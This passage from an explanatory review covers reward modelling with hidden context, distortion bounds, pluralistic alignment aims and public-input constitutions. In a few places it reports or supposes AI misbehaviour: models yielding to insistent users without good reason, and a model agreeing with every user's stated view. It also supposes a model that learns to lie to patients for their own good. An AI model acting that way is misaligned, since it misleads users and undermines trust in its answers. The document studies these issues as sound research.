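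Fixing one fault doesn't fix the other. A model that matched the vote would give the minority's answer 40% of the time, but users would still be 0.84 points worse off on average than if it always gave B. If everyone had to get the same answer, B would be best on average, but the majority wouldn't get the answer they prefer. Giving each group its own answer would be best, but a reward model can't encourage that without information about who is asking.

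### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. In the college example, it is the user's income. They prove that a reward model trained on comparisons with hidden context ranks answers by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory:

Borda count of an answer = its average win rate against the other answers

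The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score. When the loss is minimized, each answer's predicted average win rate matches its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted average win rate, so ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual average win rate.

With only two answers, this is a majority vote. With three or more, the result also depends on which other answers are in the data. Suppose the company adds answer C, a clumsier version of B. From best to worst, the majority ranks the answers A, B, C, and the minority ranks them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons against both B and C. B wins 40% against A but 100% against C, for an average of 70%. The reward model now ranks B first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

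The majority could reverse this by pretending to prefer C to B, which would cut B's average to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people can gain from misreporting their preferences. A paid labeler has little reason to do so, but an organised group rating a public chatbot might.

Hidden context is harmless if it adds the same kind of independent random error to every answer, because the reward model still ranks answers by their average benefit. Many ordinary slips of attention fit this description, but a user's income does not, because it consistently affects how useful a particular answer is. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. The college example shows why, because changing the minority's loss from 5 points to 1 changes which answer is best on average without changing any comparison.

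The researchers also found the problem in real data. They trained one reward model on Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness, one on its comparisons for harmlessness, and one on both sets, without indicating which instruction each person had followed. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The reward model trained only on harmlessness scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 4% of these prompts, compared with 52% for the one trained only on helpfulness and 25% for the one trained on both. The hidden context here was the instruction, so pooling comparisons can cause trouble even when people don't disagree about values.

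### How much benefit a training method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage with a ratio from voting theory called distortion:

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility of the trained policy

Utility is how much a person benefits from an answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the college example, if the majority values A at 0.2 and B at 0, and the minority values A at 0 and B at 1, the average utilities are 0.12 for A and 0.4 for B. A policy that always gives A then has a distortion of 0.4/0.12, or about 3.3.

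Unlike the college example, their model doesn't assume that people always choose the answer that is better for them. Each person follows a Bradley–Terry formula with their own utilities:

P(person chooses a over b) = σ(s · (u(a) − u(b)))

The number s sets how reliably people choose what benefits them more. Noise in these choices is useful because people with a weak preference choose almost at random, so the overall win rates partly reflect how strongly people feel. With s = 5, the majority in the college example chooses A only 73% of the time, while the minority chooses B more than 99% of the time, so A wins 44% of comparisons and the reward model correctly gives B the higher reward. With s = 20, the majority chooses A 98% of the time, so A wins 59% of comparisons and again gets the higher reward.

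Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person supplies one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

For large s, this is about s/2. The proof constructs a population whose comparisons don't reveal which answer is best. For example, suppose 2.3% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and the others at 0.01. With s = 4.6, every answer wins half of its comparisons against every other, so a training method can only guess which one is special. Yet the special answer has 2.3 times the average utility of any other. The minority's preference is 100 times as strong as the majority's, but because σ flattens out, it shifts their choices only about 43 times as much.

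A value of 4.6 means that people choose their least favourite answer over their favourite in 1% of comparisons between the two. The formula then gives a distortion of 2.34, which Gölz and colleagues consider quite reasonable for a worst case. Nash learning from human feedback achieves this distortion. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat on average in direct comparisons, rather than fitting a reward. Such a policy must at least tie with the one that has the highest average utility, and the shape of σ limits how much lower its own average utility can be.

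RLHF has weaker guarantees. The table gives the worst-case distortion for large s, with and without a limit on the KL divergence from the starting model:

| Method | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | About s/2 | About s/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | Between about s and s²/4 | Can grow exponentially with s |

RLHF with a KL limit has unbounded distortion for some ways of choosing which pairs to compare. This happens when people mostly compare answers a and b with a third answer, c, that the starting model almost never gives. The reward model then learns how a and b each compare with c, but the KL limit effectively restricts the policy to a and b, which the reward model may have ranked in the wrong order.

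These are worst cases for a single prompt. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared answers come from the starting model, which is closer to how developers collect data. A high average doesn't guarantee fairness. In the college example with s = 20, Nash learning without a KL limit would always give A.

Losses in practice may be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person and measured the results against other ratings. With Nash learning, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28, meaning the best single policy for that group would have given it 28% more utility. A method that used each person's group memberships reduced this to 1.08. But these results may not apply to questions people feel more strongly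 about than coffee, as poorer students do about paying for college.

### Why perfect comparisons can still fall short

Comparisons can mislead even when labelers agree. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) assumes that labelers all agree, never make mistakes and can make unlimited comparisons. It treats users' questions as voters and a language model's strategies for answering them as candidates. The language model can't recognise the ideal strategy for every question, so it has to use some strategies for many questions.

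The following table, with invented numbers, shows the utility of three strategies on three questions that the model can't tell apart:

| Question | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 2.3 |

Strategy C has the highest total but isn't the best on any single question. Zhao and colleagues call a strategy like this a compromise candidate. RLHF would choose A instead, because A wins four of its six comparisons, while C wins three and B wins two.

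Their theorem covers every training method that uses only comparisons. For any starting model with m strategies, there is some objective for which the method falls short of the best possible result by a factor that grows at least as fast as √m. Four times as many strategies can therefore double the shortfall. To prove this, they divide the questions into groups that any trained model would handle in much the same way, then choose utilities so that each group needs a different strategy. The theorem shows only that such an objective exists, and people's actual preferences may be much easier to learn.

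Zhao and colleagues give the realistic example of a model that stops to recheck its reasoning, which wastes time on easy problems but prevents mistakes on hard ones. For each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they paired two correct answers, one with rechecking and one without. A language model acting as the labeler preferred the answer without rechecking in a large majority of cases. A human labeler might choose differently, but the result suggests how comparisons could discourage useful rechecking.

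Noisy choices might reveal how strongly people feel, as they do in Gölz and colleagues' model. Zhao and colleagues doubt that developers can rely on this, because it is hard to check whether the noise follows the assumed formula. They show that the shortfall remains under a different version of the Bradley–Terry model. Asking labelers for some numerical ratings is a more promising remedy. In theory, the number of ratings needed to keep the shortfall below a fixed limit grows only with the square of log m. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) also finds comparisons insufficient. It proves that no method using only comparisons can always select the best model, because the data don't show whether a better answer to one prompt makes up for a worse answer to another.

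### The proposed trilemma

*The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2025) argues for a much broader limit, which it calls the alignment trilemma: no RLHF system can at once represent diverse human values, withstand attacks and changing conditions, and remain feasible to train. By its estimate, meeting high standards on the first two for the world's population would take a number of operations that grows at least as fast as 2^d, where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe the context. The paper presents this as a position and acknowledges that its "complexity sketches" rely on worst cases and that it has no experiments showing where current systems stand.

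The argument depends on an odd definition of representing people's values. A policy counts as representative if

|average value that people place on the policy − the system's estimate of that average| ≤ ε

In the college example, always giving A would satisfy this definition perfectly as long as the system correctly estimated the average effect as −1.4, even though it would leave 40% of users much worse off. The definition measures the accuracy of that estimate, not how well the policy serves people who differ from the average.

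Estimating an average doesn't take an enormous number of ratings either. If about 10,000 randomly chosen people rated a policy from 0 to 1, their average would probably be within 0.01 of the whole population's, whether that population was a million or eight billion. The enormous amount of work has to come from the variety of contexts. There are 2^d combinations of d yes-or-no features, or about a million billion for d = 50. Developers would need to study each combination separately only if people's wishes in one didn't help predict their wishes in another. But similar requests often call for similar answers, which is why reward models are useful.

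Sahoo and colleagues also understate how much data developers collect. They put current practice at 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons, but in 2022 InstructGPT's 33,000 ranked prompts produced at least 198,000. But those comparisons came from only about 40 labelers, so the paper's concern about small and similar groups of annotators is better supported than its claim about computation. They also write that current systems have "vast room for improvement" before they reach any theoretical limit.

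### Evidence that models express a narrower range of opinions

If training amplifies majority views, models should give the most popular answer much more often than people do. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) reviews earlier studies that found this pattern. In those studies, RLHF concentrated models' survey answers on a few options, and alignment training favoured majority or culturally dominant views.

*Demographic Pluralism* (2026) reports a similar result using GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with answers from people in many countries. For 56.8% of question-country pairs, no answer had more than 60% support. Models prompted directly still put too much probability on one answer in these cases, even on a question where the most popular answer had only 30% support.

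*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a test with 20 opinion questions, each paired with five personas (short descriptions of a person). The researchers put each of the 100 combinations to a model 50 times. For 57 combinations, the model gave the same answer every time, and for 80 it gave one answer more than 90% of the time. Many people with different opinions can fit the same short description, although some repetition is reasonable because one person would usually give the same answer twice. When the researchers specified the mix of answers they wanted, such as 30% of one and 70% of another, the model still gave the same answer in more than 94% of calls.

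Models seem to contain more information about people's opinions than their answers show. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) reports that when a model states in words what percentage of people would choose each option, its estimates are closer to real survey results than the probabilities it gives to its own answers. The information remains after training, but a user who simply asks a question doesn't benefit from it.

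These studies don't separate the effects of preference training from those of other training. Dierking and colleagues separated them in a controlled experiment, using multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. Each question had two reasonable answers that reflected opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. The researchers trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side, then tested them on new questions, including some about work and family, two topics left out of the training.

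As expected, the models came to favour the trained side. With supervised fine-tuning, they chose it on nearly all the new questions early in the first pass through the data. They also became worse at taking the other side when the prompt explicitly told them to. This decline occurred with fine-tuning on all three models, with DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and with RLHF on Llama, and a weaker KL penalty made it worse. So a user who disagrees with a model's default view may not be able to get a different one just by asking.

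Dierking and colleagues then checked whether the models could still recognise which answer matched the opposing view. When a model failed to follow the instruction, it usually failed this test too, so it wasn't simply refusing. A little extra training on recognising both views reversed the loss in Llama, raising its success at taking the requested side from near zero to more than 90% while its default view stayed mostly the same.

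Developers don't normally train a model this one-sidedly, and real preference data mixes many values. The experiment therefore shows what strong pressure in one direction can do, not how much current chatbots have lost. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) notes that survey results can also change a lot when researchers reword a prompt or let the model answer freely instead of choosing an option. It cites a later study that allowed for this and still found that models from different companies took similar stances on political topics.

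### How much disagreement is real

A defender of pooled comparisons can reply that much of the disagreement is error. In an earlier OpenAI project, researchers comparing summaries agreed only about 73% of the time, the same rate as InstructGPT's labelers, although summarising rarely involves a clash of values. *HREF* (2024) found agreement of about 60% to 74% across 11 kinds of task, after screening out annotators who misjudged more than one of ten easy pairs. Some comparisons are difficult, and averaging is a sensible way to deal with the resulting errors.

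People also agree more on some questions than on others. In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), two annotators agreed 84% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable, but 72% on which of two answers was better. If both answers are acceptable, people who are outvoted don't lose much. *RMB* (2024) reports 70% agreement on which answer was more helpful and 86% on which was more harmless. Even in the opinion surveys in *Demographic Pluralism*, one answer had more than 60% support in 43% of cases.

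This is a good defence of pooling for everyday tasks such as summarising an article. It is weaker for contested questions, partly because the annotators in these studies resembled one another. *RMB* used students, and *HREF* used native English speakers with degrees from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. A more varied group might agree less. Developers can't separate error from real disagreement in a dataset with one judgement per comparison, but they could if they asked the same people to judge the same pair again some weeks later. People would often change an answer that was a mistake and mostly repeat one that reflected their view.

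The voting analogy also has limits. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) points out that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while labelers see only a sample of the endless answers a model could write. A model might therefore produce an answer that suits both groups. In the college example, it could add one line about the Pell Grant to the end of answer A. If well-off users didn't mind the extra line and chose between the two versions at random, the new answer would beat A with 70% of the vote. But if they consistently preferred A, even slightly, the new answer would lose 60% to 40%, just as B did.

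## Attempts to represent plural values

Reasonable people hold different and sometimes incompatible values, which is called value pluralism, so developers have to decide how a model should respond when no one answer suits everyone. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) distinguishes three possible aims. Overton pluralism means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. It is named after the "Overton window", the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Steerable pluralism means faithfully adopting a perspective that someone requests. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population would.

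In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) compare the three using the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In their invented example, 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current car access.

| Aim | What the model does | What a test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Explains all three positions in one answer | Whether the answer covers the positions people hold |
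| Steerable | Argues from a requested priority, such as access for people with limited mobility | Whether the answer is faithful to that priority |
| Distributional | Picks one position each time, in the proportions 50, 30 and 20 | How closely the model's proportions match the residents' |

### How to train and measure each aim

To test for Overton pluralism, researchers first need a list of reasonable answers. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying people, grouping similar answers, and keeping those with enough support. Suppose broad expansion, current access, and exemptions all have enough support. A model explains the first two, leaves out exemptions, and adds a total ban on cars that hardly anyone wants. It has covered two of the three supported positions, and one of the three positions it presents lacks support.

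A developer could train a model to present several reasonable views by sampling many answers from it and teaching it to combine them into one. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, used separate models for different communities and another model to summarize what they wrote. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses RLHF to train one small model to present several views by itself. Ordinary preference training could have the same effect if labelers liked balanced answers, but their preference for confident ones makes this harder. Someone also has to decide which answers are reasonable. If they accept too many, the model will give weak positions the same standing as strong ones.

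For steerable pluralism, the reward model must be told whose perspective an answer should reflect, which ordinary RLHF leaves out. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes both reward models fitted to individual users and methods that adapt a model to a group. People, or a reward model trained on the requested perspective, can then judge whether an answer represents it faithfully. The main danger is stereotyping. For example, some people with limited mobility want fewer cars while others depend on a car, so a model that gives "the disabled view" may misrepresent many of them.

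Distributional pluralism has the simplest training objective. For each survey question, the developer minimises

loss = −Σ P(answer) · log Q(answer)

where P is the share of people who chose the answer and Q is the probability the model gives it. The loss is smallest when the two match. Pretraining uses the same kind of loss on web text, so base models already have some tendency to reproduce the mix of opinions they were trained on. Preference training has no such tendency, since it rewards whichever answer scores highest.

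Sorensen and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions on survey questions. They measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the distributions of the model's answers and people's answers, which is 0 when the two are identical. For US respondents, the distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for Llama 2 13B and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B. Post-training, which included supervised fine-tuning as well as RLHF, increased the distance in nearly every comparison.

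A model can closely match the preferences of a whole population and still make large errors about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, where 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two figures still correctly predicts 50% support overall, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

### Training a model on survey answers

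In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues thought it was unclear whether training on survey data would carry over to new questions. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) tested this on Llama-3.2 1B, a small open model, using 1,506 multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys. Jo trained the model on 70% of the questions and kept 15% for the final test.

The measure was the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart the answers are. One question asked what priority the government should give education spending, with four answers from "a top priority" to "should not be done". If a model moves 10% of people from the first answer to the last, the error is three times as large as if it moved them to the second.

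The average distance was 0.22 before training and 0.13 on unseen questions afterwards. However, Jo reduced it to 0.17 without training, just by making all the model's probabilities more even. So roughly half of the improvement may have come from making the model less certain rather than from teaching it what people think.

Jo also trained the model on one topic at a time and tested it on seven others. Almost every combination brought an improvement. Training on politics or COVID-19 and testing on trust in institutions produced some of the largest gains. Jo concludes that generalisation depends on how closely topics are related. This is plausible, but a model that has become less certain would probably do better on any topic where people disagree.

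The training also made the model worse on a general knowledge test in almost every subject that Jo plotted. In a second experiment, Jo trained it on open questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as what people read besides books. That improved its general knowledge scores, but the model then cut off about a third of its short stories and told jokes without punchlines. The model had a billion parameters, and a larger one might have fewer of these problems, so these results are not enough to judge the whole approach. Still, the study shows that survey training can work on new questions and can damage unrelated abilities.

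Matching the distribution of a model's answers to the public's is useful for some purposes but not others. A researcher who wants to predict a survey needs the model to reproduce the public's answers, including mistaken ones. But a resident who asks about car-free streets gains little from a position picked at random, even if the model picks each position as often as the public holds it.

### Balanced overall, agreeable to each user

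A model can also match the population perfectly by agreeing with everyone. Suppose each resident mentions an opinion before asking about car-free streets, and the model always endorses it. Across all conversations,

share of answers favouring a position = Σ (share of users with each view) × P(model favours the position | that view)

If a model always agrees with the user, its answers divide 50%, 30% and 20%, matching the split among residents. Every position appears in the model's answers, but no resident has heard a reason to reconsider their own. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should test how a model responds when a particular user expresses a view, as well as the overall spread of its answers.

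In a small test of how models respond to insistent users, Claude Sonnet 4.5 yielded 73% of the time and GPT-4o 81%. Coders found a good reason for only 18% of Claude's changes and 11% of GPT-4o's. Both models yielded least on questions that facts could help settle and most on personal and professional matters.

The researchers designed the conversations to pressure the models, so these rates don't describe everyday use, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact rates. The problem appears only once the user has taken a side, so a test that asks each question in neutral words cannot detect it.

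### Whose feedback counts

All three aims require data about what different people want, but most preference datasets record little about who gave each judgement. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records the backgrounds and stated values of 1,500 people born in 75 countries, along with 8,011 conversations they held with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants chose the topics, but the researchers asked them to include some that mattered to their values and some that people in their community would disagree about. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered, and the participant rated each answer on a sliding scale from "terrible" to "perfect". Unlike a simple comparison, these ratings give some indication of how strongly people feel, though two people may use the scale differently.

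Nearly all respondents wanted models to be factual and helpful. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their own values, and their ratings of its importance varied widely around an average of 54 out of 100.

The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among participants in the United States, and Mistral 7B was seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this variation is chance, since Kirk and colleagues found that even samples of 100 people gave quite unstable rankings. The ranking also depended on the subject. Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversial topics but not in ordinary ones, and Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

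Kirk and colleagues also simulated what would happen if a small group chose one model for everybody. In the US sample, the model chosen by 100 white participants tended to suit the population slightly better on average than the one chosen by 100 representative participants, but it suited non-white participants less well.

Even the most popular model in PRISM's US sample had only a 45% chance of getting a participant's highest rating when it appeared alongside three others, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. Participants' preferences may have had little to do with values. They marked down refusals, for example, and the researchers limited answers to about 50 words. The participants also all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated. PRISM therefore shows that the choice of raters can change which model ranks highest, but not how much of the variation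 comes from moral disagreement.

### Letting the public write the principles

Developers can also ask people what rules a model should follow, instead of inferring their values from ratings. Constitutional AI allows this because it relies on written principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such principles more easily than the "opaque choices" of crowdworkers.

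*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked 1,002 US adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The participants were broadly representative in age, gender, income and region, and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable proposals, 275 statements remained.

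Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement:

group-aware consensus = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2)

Suppose one group has 700 members and the other 300. If 98% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one support a rule, 81% of all participants agree with it, but its score is only 0.39. The lowest score among the rules included in the constitution was about 0.72. A majority therefore could not impose a rule that the other group largely opposed, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule. However, the formula does not protect minorities whose members are spread across both groups.

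A high threshold also removes the most divisive proposals, so the resulting constitution covers what the two groups agree on and omits much of what they disagree about. Those disagreements are where a model most needs guidance on plural values.

Anthropic trained one model on the public constitution and another on its own, keeping everything else the same. The two documents shared about half of their ideas, but the public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and raters found little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. It also explained why the moon landing was real, whereas the other model declined to answer.

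The public model's survey answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every US political group, from very liberal to very conservative. Huang and colleagues think this is because its principles about impartiality led it to decline more political questions. People may want a model to keep out of politics even though they have political opinions. A model can therefore follow rules that the public chose and still do worse at distributional pluralism.

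Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution. They also had to make many decisions for the participants. For example, they removed a proposal that AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no means of doing so. Nobody voted on what should happen when two principles conflict. The researchers left that to the model, and they write that resolving such conflicts needs much more human input.

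### Public input on OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a similar exercise for the Model Spec, the company's written specification for how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, chosen because people might reasonably disagree about how to answer them. For each prompt, participants ranked four answers and explained their ranking. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.

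People agreed with this ranker about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure does not measure how well the text itself matches public opinion. OpenAI notes that its ranker had already been trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it read the specification. The same average could also result from everyone disagreeing occasionally or from a few people disagreeing nearly always. The second case would be much more worrying, because the same people would be overruled nearly every time.

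OpenAI's researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which the company then reviewed internally. The public's role was advisory, and OpenAI decided to adopt some changes, postpone others and reject the rest on grounds of principle or practicality. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. Reviewers did have reasons to depart from the rankings, since a participant judging one persuasive political message may not consider the effect of generating a million of them.

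### What written specifications settle

A written specification can show a value choice in a form that anyone can dispute, whereas few people will examine the dataset that labelers' choices produce. For example, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) includes a request for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should provide the plan, and it breaks the rules if it first insists that the user justify the business ethically. Someone who thinks this gives too little weight to public health can criticise that specific decision.

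OpenAI handles conflicts between instructions through what it calls the chain of command. Each rule and instruction has a level of authority, and the model should follow the higher one. A user cannot override the ban on helping to make a bomb, but can override the default against abusive language by asking the model to roast them. This ranking establishes whose instruction prevails more clearly than which value matters more. For grey areas, the document offers worked examples and lists of considerations that the model has to weigh itself. For an agent about to take an action, the considerations include whether the action can be undone and whether it is in proportion to the task.

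OpenAI argues that more intelligent models will still need a document like the Model Spec, because people disagree about the right trade-offs and intelligence alone can't settle the disagreement. It compares the Model Spec to a constitution that needs case law for unforeseen situations. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because in most constitutional systems courts independent of the government interpret the text. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final version.

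Anthropic relies more on judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) sets out the values that the company wants its models to have, and lists several Claude models among the contributors. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the document moves from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, though it keeps some absolute limits, such as a ban on help with biological weapons. Anthropic uses the constitution to generate training data and to rank answers. Principles can cover cases that a list of rules would miss, but they make the model's behaviour harder for outsiders to predict.

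Publishing a document also doesn't guarantee that the public can use it. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany criticises Anthropic for assuming that people won't want to know the details. Shany argues that if the company thought the text too difficult for ordinary users, it should have written a version for them.

A specification does not guarantee the behaviour it describes. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, partly because they can learn to give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. Readers can hold the company to its stated values, but they need separate tests to find out whether its models follow them.

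### Negotiated norms instead of preferences

Some critics think that better surveys and clearer documents still aim at the wrong thing. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) summarises the position of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), who reject the idea that alignment means matching preferences. They argue that preferences don't fully describe people's values, and that AI systems should instead follow standards negotiated by all stakeholders.

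The café owner with the mistake in his rent may prefer praise when he shows his plan to a chatbot, but he, his brother and his bank could all accept a general rule that an assistant should point out ruinous mistakes. Such a rule can protect people from what they want in the moment and reflect the interests of people outside the conversation.

Kazeev and Phan reply that negotiators may agree on bad norms. Where most people get jobs through family connections, for example, negotiators could easily approve of the practice. Negotiation is also difficult in practice because nobody can assemble everyone affected by a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic and OpenAI each consulted about 1,000 people, who voted or ranked answers separately and had little chance to bargain with one another.

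Negotiating norms also depends on preferences, since people accept or reject a norm partly according to what they want. This doesn't defeat the proposal, but it suggests that preferences are better treated as evidence of which rules people could accept than as a target to maximise. Collective Constitutional AI is a rough step in that direction, because its participants voted on rules rather than on answers.

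### An objective floor beneath pluralism

Kazeev and Phan want some standards that no vote can change. In their view, a model should aim for competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. Within those limits, they welcome pluralism. A model should adapt to local language and customs, and present the range of reasonable views on questions such as growth versus conservation. Car-free streets would be another such question.

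They argue that the floor differs from ordinary values because each part can be tested without relying on public opinion. The accuracy of a claim can be checked against the facts, the competence of advice against its results, and the honesty of a statement against the model's own estimate of what is true. Honesty is a strict limit because a model trained only on outcomes might learn to lie to people for their own good, for example by exaggerating a treatment's benefits so that patients keep taking it.

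This is a strong argument against letting a population's misconceptions decide what a model says about vaccines. It works less well for moral questions, including some that Kazeev and Phan use to show why a floor is necessary. They point out that 67 countries criminalise consensual same-sex relations, and that a model aligned with local majorities might have to go along with this. But they use "lawfulness" to mean that a state applies its rules predictably and impartially, and a state could enforce such a ban that way. A model could also describe the law accurately and honestly while advising a user to obey it. An objection to the law itself requires a principle such as equality or privacy, which none of the four standards supplies.

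Kazeev and Phan treat unjust laws as a separate problem, which leaves a gap in what was supposed to be the most secure part of the minimum standard. Human rights could fill this gap, but people disagree about those too, so someone would again have to decide which rights count. Sorensen and colleagues also allow limits on what a pluralistic model may say. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether to set limits than about which limits to set and how much variation to allow within them.

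### Whether any fixed statement can be enough

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that no fixed statement of values can keep increasingly capable and independent AI systems aligned. This would apply to a reward model, a constitution or a negotiated set of norms. The argument combines three older problems in philosophy:

- Facts about what people choose do not establish what they ought to choose, a point that goes back to David Hume.
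- Some values have no common measure. Isaiah Berlin held that liberty and equality, for example, can conflict without there being any correct exchange rate between them.
- AI systems change the world in ways that alter what the words in a specification mean. "Transparency" once meant giving a clear explanation. Now that a model can write a clear explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer, the word could mean two different things.

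Spizzirri claims that the usual remedy for each problem runs into another problem. A developer can keep several values separate instead of adding them up, but the model must eventually take one action, and data about people's choices can't show which value should take priority. If the developer chooses a priority anyway, the situation may change and make that choice out of date.

Developers can revise their specifications, as OpenAI does, and Spizzirri accepts that this helps. But he calls each revision a newer "dead snapshot", because the model's target stays fixed between revisions. He wants systems whose values develop continuously through contact with people and with the consequences of their actions.

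This reply does not show that revision is inadequate. National constitutions are also fixed between amendments, and they can work well if courts interpret them sensibly and legislators fix what goes wrong. Whether revision is enough depends on whether people can correct a rule as fast as its meaning changes, which varies between systems. Spizzirri agrees that fixed specifications are often adequate for limited tools under human supervision. His warning applies more strongly to agents that act for long periods without supervision.

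Berlin's point is also compatible with a written document. Judges often have to choose between privacy and free expression with no common measure for comparing them, and they can give reasons that others can examine. A specification can call for a model to decide case by case in the same way. Spizzirri expects his own alternative to handle such conflicts, so he can't fault written principles for leaving room for judgement.

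The alternative has not been built, and Spizzirri leaves open whether it can be. He acknowledges that a system that forms its own values might drift away from human ones or be manipulated, and that checking it would be at least as hard as checking a fixed specification. He hopes people could watch its values develop and intervene when something goes wrong, as psychologists do with children. But they would need a standard for judging when something has gone wrong, and he admits that this standard could become fixed too.
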